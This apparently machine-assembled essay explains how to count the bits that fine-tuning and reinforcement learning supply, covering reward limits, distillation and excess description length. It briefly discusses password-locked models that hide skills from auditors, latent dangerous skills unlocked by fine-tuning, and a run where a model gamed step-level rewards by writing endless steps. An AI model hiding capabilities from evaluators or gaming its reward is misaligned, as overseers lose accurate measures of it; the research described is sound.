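# Counting the bits that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning supply: how to tell elicited skills from taught ones

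## Elicitation, teaching and the three things one can count in bits

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. It gets most of its abilities from a long initial training on general text. Developers then train it further on narrower material, which usually raises its scores on particular tasks. The rise can come from *elicitation*, which is training or prompting that brings out a skill the model already had, or from *teaching*, which is training that gives the model a skill it lacked. The *base model* is the model before the training under study.

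Test scores often cannot distinguish elicited skills from taught ones. Suppose that two base models score zero on a set of chemistry problems, and that the same further training takes both to 80%. One could already solve the problems before training, but scored zero because it treated each problem as the start of an exam paper and wrote more problems instead of answering. The other had not learned any chemistry. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that an observer who compares only demonstrated behaviour may be unable to tell a latent capability from an absent one.

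Whether a skill is latent or absent matters most when the skill is dangerous. Anyone who can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on data of their own choosing, may be able to unlock a latent skill with very little data and computing power. Teaching an absent skill takes more of both, and the amount is easier to predict. According to *Bits That Count*, which measures the information that models take in during fine-tuning, a few bits in a single example can in many cases unlock a large part of a model's maximum performance when the skill is latent. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have repeatedly drawn latent capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release. A score of zero on a safety evaluation is therefore reassuring only if the evaluator has another reason to think the skill is absent.

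### Having a skill and showing it

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, offer working definitions but say they know of no rigorous ones. A system *exhibits* a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it for some "reasonable" prompt, and a prompt is reasonable only if it does not effectively provide the capability. Their example is translating single words from French to English. A prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not, because a model with no French could look the words up.

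Under this definition, it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because an untried prompt might elicit it. Greenblatt and colleagues call a capability *hidden* from an auditor if a prompt that elicits it exists but the auditor does not know that prompt. To test how well training recovers a skill known to be present, they built models that show the skill only when the prompt contains a password.

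As Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge, the definition also leaves out skills that fine-tuning could easily elicit but that no reasonable prompt, known or unknown, would bring out. The present question has to cover those skills, and the natural remedy is to apply the same condition to training data, so that training elicits a skill if the data do not themselves supply it. Ten French words with their English translations show the model which task it faces, and if it can then translate several thousand other words, those translations must come from the base model. A training set that lists every word in the test supplies the translations itself, as a dictionary would. The boundary between these two cases is a matter of quantity, so it helps to have a unit for measuring how much the data supply.

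### Two ways of training

In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learns to predict the tokens of demonstrations, such as worked solutions by human experts or a stronger model. For each token in a demonstration, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make that token more probable given the tokens before it.

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) uses no demonstrations. The model writes its own answers, and an automatic check scores them, for instance by comparing the final number with the known solution or by running a program against tests. Training then makes the successful answers more likely. One complete answer with its score is called an *episode*, or rollout.

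The usual algorithms for this are *policy gradients*. The policy is the model in training, and the gradient is the direction in which to move its weights. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes each update as the direction that would make a sampled answer more likely, multiplied by a number for how good that answer was. A positive number raises the probability of the answer, and a negative one lowers it.

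A common variant, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), obtains the number by comparing answers to the same problem. Suppose two of the model's eight answers are correct, and correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0. Subtracting the group mean of 0.25 leaves +0.75 for each correct answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. (Standard GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, a step that some later versions omit.) Every token in an answer receives the same number, so the update makes everything in the two correct answers more likely, including unhelpful steps, and everything in the six wrong ones less likely. If all eight answers are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards.

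A demonstration may contain a chemical fact or a proof technique that the model has never produced. In RLVR with a simple right-or-wrong check, the model writes every solution itself, and only the problems and the scores come from outside.

### Bits, entropy and code length

A *bit* is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true. More generally, an outcome of probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, called its *surprisal*. If a French word has 4,096 equally likely English translations, learning the right one yields 12 bits, because 4,096 is 2¹². A dictionary of 4,096 such entries holds 49,152 bits, and ten sample entries hold 120. An outcome with 90% probability yields only 0.15 bits.

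*Entropy* is the average surprisal over all outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because heads carries little information and tails, which carries more, is rare. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that entropy is also a lower bound on the average number of bits a sender needs to communicate an outcome to someone else (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, *From Entropy to Epiplexity*).

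*Mutual information* measures how much, on average, learning one thing reduces the entropy of another. If eight rules are equally likely to govern a task, and four of them answer "yes" to a question and four "no", the correct answer removes half the rules and so gives 1 bit about which rule holds. Mutual information can never exceed the entropy of either quantity, so a yes/no label gives at most 1 bit on average. Donoway and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that a label with little entropy of its own can share log₂ *m* bits with the rule, where *m* is the number of candidate rules. An unlikely label can give more than its average on a particular occasion. If only one of the eight rules predicts "yes", and "yes" is the answer, the learner gets all 3 bits, but that happens one time in eight, and the average over both answers is 0.54 bits.

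Language models enter this picture through their training loss. When a model assigns probability *q* to the token that actually comes next, its *cross-entropy loss* on that token is log₂(1/*q*) bits, which is also the length of the code that a sender would need for the token if sender and receiver both used the model's predictions. A token to which the model gave a probability of one quarter costs 2 bits. If training raises the probability to one half, the cost falls to 1. Wrong expectations lengthen the code: someone who encodes a fair coin in the belief that it lands heads nine times in ten spends 1.74 bits per toss where 1 would do. Prediction and compression are in this sense the same activity. (Many papers give losses in nats, which use the natural logarithm; 0.69 nats make 1 bit.)

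### Supplied, absorbed, written down

The question of how many bits training supplied has at least three answers, and arguments about elicitation go wrong when people switch from one answer to another partway through.

The **bits supplied** are the most information that the training signal can carry. For demonstrations, one can calculate this by adding up the loss on every token during the first pass through the data. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, estimates that this is usually about 1 bit per token, so a million tokens of demonstrations supply about a million bits. For policy gradients, the same study estimates roughly 1 bit per episode, however long the answer. Its run on 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 sampled answers to each, therefore supplied at most 320,000 bits.

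The **bits absorbed** are the predictive structure that the model takes from the signal and can use on new examples. They can be far fewer than the bits supplied. If we label 1,000 examples by tossing a fair coin, the labels supply 1,000 bits, but training on them does not help the model predict the next toss. Donoway and colleagues use this case to check excess description length, their measure of absorbed bits, which should be zero for random labels.

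The model may well have memorized the random labels, and this should be counted separately. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what a model contains about a particular dataset from what it contains about the process that generated the data. The paper estimates that GPT-family models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter (weight). A model with a million parameters could thus memorize about 3.6 million coin tosses without having absorbed anything in the sense that matters here.

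The third quantity is the number of **bits needed to write down the weight change**, which is the length of a file that turns the base model into the trained one. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added parameters while the original weights stay fixed. The smallest version that Thinking Machines applied to Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, adds about 3 million. At 16 bits each, they take up about 48 million bits, which is 150 times the most that the rewards in the mathematics run could have supplied, so most of the file cannot be information from the rewards.

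Compressing the file helps only to a limited extent. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) points out that methods which compress the parameters directly produce codes whose length grows with the size of the model, whatever the model has learned. A network with billions of parameters trained on only a few data points must in principle have a short description, but its weights typically do not look simple. One can instead encode the training data using the model's predictions as it trains, but that code includes bits for the randomness in the data as well as for the learning, and it keeps growing after the model has stopped improving.

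Their method tries to avoid both problems. A student model proposes samples of text, a stronger teacher model selects which ones the student trains on, and the code records only the selections, so it uses bits mainly where teacher and student disagree. This code is often orders of magnitude shorter than the data-based code, which is good evidence that neither the size of the weights nor the size of the dataset reliably measures how much a model absorbed.

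One can also keep the file small from the start by training only a few parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters come to 1,600 bits, which is too few to hold a large body of new facts.

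### Eight readings and a thousand facts

A few bits can be enough to elicit a skill that a model already has. A base model given only a French word followed by an arrow could do eight things with the word: translate it into English or German, or give its plural, its gender, a synonym, an opposite, a rhyme or a definition. If the user is equally likely to want any of the eight, choosing among them takes 3 bits. Three yes/no answers are enough if each halves the list, and so is a single demonstration, *chat* → *cat*, if no other reading would produce that output. The model then translates every French word it already knew, perhaps thousands of them. The same 3 bits help with every later question, which is the sound part of Donoway and colleagues' idea that one label does the work of many bits.

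If a coin flip assigns each of 1,000 invented nouns a gender, masculine or feminine, the base model is no help, because the nouns did not exist when it was trained. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists, so specifying the full list takes 1,000 bits. A learner with only 3 bits can know three genders and guess the other 997, for an expected score of barely more than 50%. The simplest way to reach 80% is to learn 600 genders and guess the rest, which takes 600 bits. A code that spreads its errors over the whole list can use fewer, but in this case of teaching the theoretical minimum is about 278 bits, compared with the 3 or so that give the same score in a case of elicitation.

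A small supply of bits can show that a model already had a skill, but a large supply is much weaker evidence that training taught it. If a training signal could carry at most 100 bits and the model afterwards scores 80% on the genders, it must have had some of them already. But a hundred demonstrations of 50 tokens each supply around 5,000 bits at the usual rate, even if the model lacked only the 3-bit choice of reading.

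*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes a common argument that rewards convey very few bits, so reinforcement learning can only bring out behaviour that the base model already has. This argument would be nearly conclusive for the invented genders, because coin tosses have no shorter description and can't be worked out by thinking, but many skills are not like that.

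Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that reached superhuman strength without any human games to learn from. It began with only the rules and a learning algorithm, both of which are simple to describe. In their view, a learner with limited computing power clearly learns a substantial amount by working out the consequences of the rules, which is most of its job. Classical information theory seems to imply instead that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, since everything it came to know followed from the rules. Mathematics, on which developers often use RLVR, is more like AlphaZero's games than like the list of genders in this respect, because a proof follows from the axioms. A model that lacked the skill of finding proofs might acquire it through long practice with very few bits from outside.

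## How much one scalar reward can tell a model

Each episode of RLVR ends in a single number, the *scalar reward*. In *LoRA Without Regret*, written with Thinking Machines, John Schulman used this fact to derive the estimate of roughly 1 bit per episode.

### From one score to the final weights

Suppose we train a model to do arithmetic on a set of problems, and only the checking program has the answer key. We want to know how much information about the key can get into the model's weights. We treat the problems, the base model and the training program as known from the start, so we count only the information that the scores add.

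The model reads a problem and samples an answer, which depends on the problem, the model's current weights and a random number generator. Someone who already knew the problem and the weights would learn nothing about the answer key from reading the model's answer, however long it was.

The program then compares the answer with the key and returns pass or fail. This is the only step that adds new information about the key to the episode. The score carries at most as much information as its entropy, which is at most 1 bit for pass or fail.

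Next, the training program calculates new weights from the old ones, the problem, the answer and the score. The *data processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory, guarantees that a calculation cannot yield more information about something than its inputs contain. The update therefore adds at most 1 bit about the key, even if it changes billions of weights.

In the second episode the model samples from the new weights, so its answer does depend on the key, by way of the first score. But the count already includes that score, and the only fresh information is the second one. The same holds for every later episode, and the contributions add up:

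information about the key added to the final weights ≤ H(R₁) + H(R₂ | history) + … + H(Rₙ | history) ≤ *n* bits

Here R₁ to Rₙ are the pass/fail scores of *n* episodes, and H is the entropy of each score given everything that came before it.

A thought experiment gives the same limit. Suppose a second laboratory has the base model, the problems in order, the training program and the random seeds, but not the answer key. If its computers do the arithmetic in exactly the same way, the only other thing it needs to rebuild the trained model is the list of scores, which is *n* bits long for *n* episodes.

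Thinking Machines states the limit for the *advantage*, the number by which a policy gradient multiplies each answer's direction. If the advantage can take *B* different values, it carries at most log₂ *B* bits. Adding up this limit across answers can overcount when the algorithm compares answers within a group. In a group of eight, subtracting the mean can produce 15 different advantages, which would allow 3.9 bits per answer, or about 31 bits for the group. It is safer to count the bits in the scores, because all eight advantages are computed from the same eight one-bit scores and so carry at most 8 bits between them.

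### Two training runs

The 320,000 scores from the mathematics run at Thinking Machines, 32 for each problem, fit in a 40-kilobyte file. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, took 10,400 training steps, according to the same post, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. That makes about 5.3 million episodes and so at most 5.3 million bits, or two thirds of a megabyte. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports the same numbers of questions and answers for a version with 32 billion parameters and allows answers of up to 32,768 tokens, so a single bit may be the only feedback on an answer as long as one or more short book chapters.

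For problems with one right final answer, even these totals are too high. The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) proves a tighter limit by counting the patterns of scores that can occur. Thirty-two answers to one problem contain at most 32 different final numbers. Either one of those numbers is right or none is, so there are at most 33 possible patterns, and the whole group of scores can supply at most log₂ 33, or about 5, bits. This lowers the ceiling for the mathematics run from 320,000 bits to about 50,000. If every question in the DeepSeek run had a single right answer, its ceiling would fall to about 1.4 million. The limit does not apply to programming problems, where many different programs can pass the tests and any combination of the 32 may succeed.

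The actual information can be far below even this. Suppose the answer to a problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, all equally likely to the model. The counting argument allows up to 4.1 bits from sixteen different guesses, but usually all of them will be wrong, which rules out only 16 of the 1,000 numbers. By the formula in *sft v rl*, the sixteen scores give 0.18 bits on average.

### Why the pass rate matters

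A pass/fail score carries a full bit only if both results are equally likely. If an answer passes with probability *p*, the entropy of its score is

H(*p*) = *p* log₂(1/*p*) + (1 − *p*) log₂(1/(1 − *p*)).

Strictly, *p* is the probability of a pass as judged by someone who has seen all the earlier scores. The model's pass rate approximates *p* well once the model has tried the problem, or others like it, many times. A problem yields no information if the model is known to always solve it or to always fail it.

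Showing the model a correct answer gives it more information than a scalar reward does. If one in a hundred of the model's own answers would be correct, a demonstration picks out that hundredth and supplies log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits about what counts as correct. The difference in information between the two kinds of training grows as the problem gets harder for the model.

| Pass rate *p* | Average bits from a pass/fail score, H(*p*) | Bits from a shown correct answer, log₂(1/*p*) |
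|---|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.00001 | 0.00018 | 16.6 |

In the last row, one demonstration supplies as many bits as about 90,000 scores. Neither column depends on the length of the answer, a point that *sft v rl* credits to the researcher Ahmad Beirami. A 500-token demonstration still supplies about 500 bits by the usual count of training loss, but most of those bits concern its wording. At a pass rate of 1%, 6.6 bits would be enough to separate right answers from wrong ones.

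The advantage of demonstrations also depends on someone else having found the answer. A model with a 1% pass rate needs about 100 attempts to find one itself. The success provides 6.6 bits and the 99 failures together provide about 1.4, for a total of 8 bits, or again 0.08 bits per attempt.

A demonstration of the one right answer never supplies less information than a score, since anyone who knows the right answer can work out the score. At high pass rates the two formulas seem to show the opposite. With *p* at 0.9, H(*p*) is 0.47 bits and log₂(1/*p*) is only 0.15, but the first is an average over both results and the second is the surprisal of the likelier one. Suppose the model gives 90% to one answer and spreads the other 10% evenly over ten alternatives. Learning the right answer then supplies 0.80 bits on average, while learning only whether the favourite is right supplies 0.47.

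The pass rate also lowers the totals for whole runs. If the answers in the mathematics run had passed 10% of the time throughout, the 320,000 scores could have carried at most about 150,000 bits, and the tighter limit for groups would lower that further.

### Bits per token and per unit of computing power

Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) divides the information in a score by the number of tokens a model generates to get it. Ord assumed that episodes run to more than 10,000 tokens for reasoning models of the generation of o1, OpenAI's first, because DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, an American mathematics competition, and a later version used about 23,000. One bit per episode is then less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that would take a person an hour or two, Ord guessed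 an episode length of a million tokens, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token.

In pretraining, the long initial training on general text, every token provides information. Ord puts the maximum at 16 bits per token for a model that knows nothing and at about 3 bits for most of the training. Since a token takes a broadly similar amount of computing power in pretraining and reinforcement learning, Ord concludes that reinforcement learning on the longest tasks offers on the order of a millionth as much information per unit of computing power. At 10,000 tokens per episode, the same figures give about one 30,000th as much.

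The figure of 3 bits per token is also an upper limit, and Ord's check on it is weak. Ord estimates that GPT-4 has a trillion parameters of about 30 bits each and trained on ten trillion tokens, which leaves room for 3 bits per token. But a parameter does not usefully store 30 bits. Thinking Machines cites experiments in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, and at that rate GPT-4 would have stored 0.2 bits per token. The gap between the two kinds of training would shrink by a factor of 15 but would still be very large.

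A more serious difficulty is that some bits are more useful than others. Ord concedes that success or failure is nearly always relevant to a task, whereas pretraining includes bits about details like the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* bases its whole explanation on this difference. It accepts the bit count but notes that reinforcement learning often produces strong gains within ten training steps, which at DeepSeek's batch size yield 5,120 scores, or at most 640 bytes. The post argues that those few bits all concern success, while most of the bits in ordinary text concern something else and act as noise. As support, it reports that fine-tuning a model on its own successful answers works less well than a policy gradient, but it gives no data.

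*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) describes how reward could separate the features of an answer that affect correctness from those that don't. Suppose that half of the sampled answers open with a greeting, and that greetings have no effect on correctness. Greetings then appear equally often in correct and incorrect answers, so over many answers the updates towards and away from them cancel. Checking the arithmetic appears more often in correct answers, so the updates towards it accumulate. A model trained only on demonstrations has no scores to compare, so its training treats the greeting and the arithmetic check as equally worth copying.

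The cancellation takes many samples, though, and many more when success is rare. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) proves that if only successes earn a reward, the signal-to-noise ratio of one episode's gradient is at most the square root of the pass rate. This ratio compares the average push in a given direction with the typical size of a single push. At a pass rate of 1%, it is at most 0.1. Averaging over *n* independent episodes improves the ratio by √*n*, so the learner needs about 100 episodes before the signal matches the noise. At a pass rate of 0.001%, it needs about 100,000. The bits are relevant to the task, as the reply to Ord maintains, but a single episode's gradient is mostly noise unless the model already succeeds fairly often. This is consistent with the fast gains, because developers usually apply RLVR to models that already have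 some success.

### Rare successes and long gradients

Schulman's limit started an argument among machine-learning researchers on Twitter, much of which *sft v rl* collects. Rishabh Agarwal objected that a bit confirming a one-in-a-million solution should move the weights more than a bit confirming a one-in-ten solution. He is right about the individual successes, since the rare one carries 19.9 bits and the common one 3.3. But the rare success comes only once in a million episodes on average, and the failures in between carry almost no information, so the average is about 0.00002 bits per episode. H(*p*) already includes the rare success, weighted by its probability.

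A lucky run can find a one-in-a-million solution early and so gain more than one bit per episode, but not much more. There are only 2ⁿ possible lists of *n* scores, and a list that carries more than *n* + 20 bits must have a probability below 2 to the power −(*n* + 20). The combined probability of all such lists is therefore less than one in a million.

Dimitris Papailiopoulos and Aryaman Arora discussed whether the size of the gradient gets around the limit. The training program can calculate the direction that would make an answer more likely before the check has run, even though the gradient has a coordinate for every trainable weight, possibly billions, and differs from one answer to the next. The score determines only whether the weights move along that direction, and how far or whether forward or backward. With two possible scores, there are two possible updates, both known in advance,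 so the score supplies at most one bit.

The many coordinates contain information, but none of it is about the key. Some was already in the base model, and some records which tokens the random number generator picked. Morris and colleagues make the same distinction when they note that reinforcement learning gives the model more data than demonstrations do, because it samples new answers at every pass, but less information about the task. The weights can therefore change a lot even when the scores supply very few bits.

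### What the count takes as given

The derivation treats the problems as known, so it doesn't count the information in the choice of problems. An expert can put a good deal of information into that choice. Picking 10,000 problems from a pool of 100,000 can convey up to about 47,000 bits, and ordering them can convey up to another 118,000. Together that is about half of the 320,000 bits that Schulman counted for the scores. A random selection in random order carries no information about the key, and an expert's curriculum probably carries a small fraction of the maximum. Even so, 320,000 bits is not a limit on all the information that came from outside. The problem texts can also contain facts, definitions and hints that the base model lacked.

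Developers often try each problem on the model before training and keep those it solves some of the time. This filter uses scores from the answer key, so a full count of the bits would include the trial episodes. It would also include choices between finished runs. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates for each size of update and kept the best, which adds at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8, bits per choice. That is negligible beside hundreds of thousands of scores, but less so beside a few dozen.

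The derivation has a larger gap when the model uses tools, because it assumes that the model writes every token of the episode after the problem itself. An agent also reads files, search results and error messages that it did not write. A policy gradient does not train the model to predict this outside text, but the text affects what the model writes next and so enters the calculation of the update. The limit for such an episode is the entropy of the score plus whatever information the outside text holds. This matters most for Ord's lowest estimate, less than one bit per million tokens, because it is based on long software tasks in which the model reads such text. The estimate is correct for the score, but the model could learn more than that from the whole episode.

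### Giving the model more than a score

Susan Zhang objected in the Twitter debate that the one-bit limit applies to a particular design, not to reinforcement learning in general. Thinking Machines agrees, and mentions that a model might learn far more per episode from methods that train it to predict what it will observe. Within policy gradients, the obvious way to raise the limit is to use a finer score. A score from 1 to 10 can carry 3.3 bits, and a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32, although Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few of them.

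A second remedy is to score parts of the answer separately. If each of *T* tokens is marked right or wrong, the limit rises from 1 bit to *T* bits. *sft v rl* gives an example that reaches this limit, in which each target token is a coin toss and the marks reveal the entire target. A single score cannot show where an error lies. *STRIDE* (2026) observes that answers with quite different logical mistakes can receive the same score, which then gives the model no way to tell them apart.

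In on-policy distillation, the student model writes its own answer, as in RLVR, and a stronger teacher model then calculates the probability it would have given each token. Training lowers the probability of tokens that the student rated much likelier than the teacher did. *On-Policy Distillation*, by Kevin Lu at Thinking Machines Lab, compares this method with training on rewards. The experiment first used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics, which took 70 steps to reach its final level. The trained model then served as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model, which reached the same level in fewer than 10 steps. Lu estimates that distillation used 50 to 100 times less compute.

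The post describes this as the difference between a fixed number of bits per episode and a number that grows with the length of the answer. But the teacher had started from the same base model and learned from scores alone. By the data processing inequality, its marks could hold no more information about the answer key than those scores had given it. Distillation delivered the same information faster, without the search that had first uncovered it. In a further run, the experimenters graded 5,120 answers to a single problem, a limit from calculus. The student came close to the teacher's general level on AIME, although a pass/fail check on that problem could have revealed only its answer.

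Two later papers fit this division of labour. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained very small adapters on mathematics. Over the same number of steps, training on a teacher's scores produced rewards about 10% higher than direct RLVR did. The teacher itself had been trained by RLVR. In *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) propose as a general principle that sparse rewards are most useful for training models that can explore, while a teacher's dense scores are most useful for compressing what those models have found.

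In theory, written feedback can carry the most information. In *LLM-as-a-Coach* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns its assessment of each answer into general advice. A copy of the model reads the advice, and the student, which doesn't see it, learns to write as that copy would. The paper calculates that 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 could carry about 17,600 bits, over 5,000 times as much as a mark from 1 to 10. According to a footnote in the paper, this is the capacity of the channel, and the usable information may be much smaller. At about 1 bit per token for ordinary text, the figure would be roughly 1,000 bits.

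In some runs, even less information came from outside the model. Ye and colleagues had Qwen3-8B coach itself, so the advice came from a model with the same knowledge as the student. The new information was in the marking criteria, which GPT-4o had written beforehand. The baseline with a 1-to-10 mark used the same criteria. Coaching raised the score on held-out prompts from 78.1 to 80.0, compared with 79.2 for the baseline. It also beat the baseline on all four other tests, by up to 3.4 points, but these differences are far smaller than a factor of 5,000.

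### More bits and more learning

The limit applies only to the bits the reward supplies, so a model may learn more or less than the size of the signal suggests.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues changed both the training signal and how it is used. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), the model writes an answer, reads feedback on it, and recalculates the probability of each token in that answer given the feedback. Training moves the model towards these revised probabilities. On programming problems, the feedback was the kind of message a programmer would get, such as a report of a division by zero with the line and the input that caused it. Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% on LiveCodeBench v6, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO that used only the scores. This is what one would expect if the limited information in the scores had been holding the model back.

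The same method also did better than GRPO when both received only scores. Hübotter and colleagues took a correct answer from the model's own attempts and used it as feedback on the failed attempts at the same question. Average accuracy across science questions and tool use was 70.2%, against 66.6% for GRPO. On chemistry, five hours of training raised Olmo3-7B-Instruct from 22.8% to 80.0%, while the better of two GRPO versions reached 57.5%. The method wrote much shorter answers, so it may have fitted more episodes into the time, and GRPO scored higher on some subjects. Still, each episode supplied at most one bit under both methods, so a good part of the difference must come from GRPO leaving some of the information in the scores unused.

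A denser reward can also lead to less improvement. In a 2026 Stanford course project, *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density*, Gernitis trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on competition mathematics with three kinds of reward, using the same algorithm. Before training, the model solved 37.5% of the held-out problems. Each run had 100 training steps of 16 answers, so the runs with one score per answer received at most 1,600 bits, and at most about 930 by the tighter limit for groups of four. They ended at about 52%. The runs in which a larger model scored every token, up to 1,536 per answer, ended at about 43%. The runs in which another model scored every reasoning step peaked at 48% and then fell to zero, because the trained model had learned to increase its reward by writing more and more steps until it no longer gave an answer.

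The project is small, with 100 test problems and three runs for each setting, and the teacher's very long answers may have hurt the student, whose answers had a length limit. But the ranking makes sense given what the extra bits measured. The single score came from comparing the final answer with the key. The marks for each token measured resemblance to the larger model, and the marks for each step measured how plausible the step looked to a model without access to the key. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, includes the basic question of when pass/fail rewards are enough and when a learner needs something richer.

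## Counting the bits a model absorbs from demonstrations

A developer can add up the bits that a set of demonstrations supplies, but the total does not show how many of them the model can use on new examples. Donoway and colleagues measure the usable part with excess description length (EDL). It compares the number of bits needed to encode the training labels while the model is still learning with the number needed to encode as many fresh labels after training. A label is what the model has to predict in a demonstration, such as the English translation of a French word.

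### Sending labels instead of weights

EDL is based on *prequential coding*, an idea that goes back to a 1984 paper by the statistician A. P. Dawid. "Prequential" is short for "predictive sequential". Donoway and colleagues explain the idea with an example. Alice has fine-tuned a model on 100 French words and their translations, and she wants Bob to have the same model. Bob has the base model, the training program and the French words, but not the translations. Alice could send the new weights, which might take billions of bits, but she would need fewer bits to send the translations and let Bob repeat the training.

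Alice can send less than the full translation each time, because the predictions of Bob's model already give him some information about it. Both run the model on the first word. Alice encodes the correct translation using the model's predictions, and Bob decodes it using the same predictions from his copy. Both then train on the completed pair in exactly the same way, so their copies stay identical. The better the updated model predicts the next translation, the fewer bits Alice needs to send it. They continue until Bob has all 100 translations. Further passes over the data require no more bits, since Bob already has everything he needs to make them.

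The length of Alice's whole message is the sum of the losses on the labels, each taken just before the model trained on that label. This is the *prequential description length* of the data. The more traditional method is to write down the model first and then the data as encoded by the model. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) showed by experiment that deep networks can compress their training data even when the bits needed to encode their huge number of parameters are included. With prequential coding, Alice doesn't need to encode the parameters, because Bob rebuilds them.

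### From the length of the message to EDL

Some of Alice's bits are ones that no amount of learning would save. If a French word has two equally good translations, telling Bob which one the dataset uses costs 1 bit even with a perfect model. EDL removes such bits by subtracting what *n* new labels would cost with the final model:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *n* × L(test)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss in bits on label *i* just before the model trains on it, and L(test) is the final model's average loss on held-out labels from the same source.

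Ordinary training logs contain nearly everything needed to calculate EDL. The sum in the formula comes from the training losses during the first pass through the data. Most programs record these losses as an average per token in nats for each batch, so multiplying by the number of label tokens in the batch and dividing by 0.69 gives the batch's total in bits. The calculation also requires the finished model's loss on a test set, which takes a single evaluation to measure. Later passes through the training data add nothing to the sum, but they raise EDL if they lower the test loss.

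Suppose two models each train on 100 labels, and each model's loss falls from 2.0 bits per label to 0.2. The first model reaches 0.2 after two examples, so its message is 2 × 2.0 + 98 × 0.2 = 23.6 bits long. Encoding 100 fresh labels at the final loss would take 20 bits, so its EDL is 3.6 bits. The second model improves steadily over all 100 examples. Its average loss is 1.1 bits, so its message is 110 bits long and its EDL is 90 bits. Tests run only before and after training would show no difference between the two models.

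Both models improved by 1.8 bits per label, and dividing EDL by this improvement gives 2 for the quick learner and 50 for the slow one. EDL is thus the improvement multiplied by the effective number of examples the model needed to achieve it. Donoway and colleagues describe EDL as an upper bound on how much training improves the loss, but their equations make EDL per example a lower bound. It equals the average loss during the first pass minus the final loss, which for the quick learner is 0.036 bits, a fiftieth of the 1.8-bit improvement.

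EDL adapts an older measure, surplus description length, from *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020). That measure is the area between the curve of loss against amount of data and a horizontal line at a chosen target loss. If the target is unrealistically low, or the data run out before the learner reaches it, the result is a lower bound. Donoway and colleagues instead put the line at the loss the model reached, which makes the measure usable on small datasets. Finzi and colleagues use the same area to estimate how much structure a model has taken from its data, and find that it is typically orders of magnitude smaller than the random part of the data.

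### The choice of training program

EDL depends on how one trains as well as on what the model knew beforehand. If the quick learner starts from the same base model and trains on the same 100 labels, but with a very low learning rate, the first pass barely changes the model. Many further passes then bring the test loss down to the same 0.2. Encoding the labels during the first pass takes 200 bits, and encoding the fresh labels still takes 20, so EDL is now 180 bits, twice the figure for the slow learner.

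Batching has a similar effect. Training programs usually process several examples before each update, so every label in the first batch has to be encoded with the untrained model. With 32 examples per batch, the first batch alone contributes 32 × 1.8 = 57.6 bits. Such a run could not yield an EDL of 3.6 bits, even if two examples would have been enough.

Donoway and colleagues regard this dependence as desirable, since training methods differ in how efficiently they extract information, and they advise keeping the method fixed when comparing models or tasks. That works for comparisons, but the absolute EDL needs more careful interpretation. A small EDL shows that few bits were enough, while a large one may only reflect inefficient training.

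Small EDL values are also hard to measure, because EDL is the difference between two large sums. If the losses on individual labels typically vary by 1 bit, the total for 100 labels varies by about 10 bits from one training set to the next, so one run is not enough to distinguish an EDL of 3.6 bits from zero. The test loss is also uncertain, by about 0.03 bits with 1,000 test labels. The formula multiplies this error by *n*, giving 3 bits for 100 training examples and about 300 bits for 10,000. Donoway and colleagues suggest reporting confidence intervals, which are essential for a claim that a few bits unlocked a skill.

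### Zero, negative and memorized bits

Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is not negative on average if training and test examples are drawn independently from the same population and no training step is expected to make the model worse on that population. The loss on each label is measured before the model trains on it, so the expected loss equals the model's average loss on the population at that moment. If training never makes the model worse on average, the final model's expected loss is no higher than that of any earlier version, and each of the *n* differences in the sum is zero or more.

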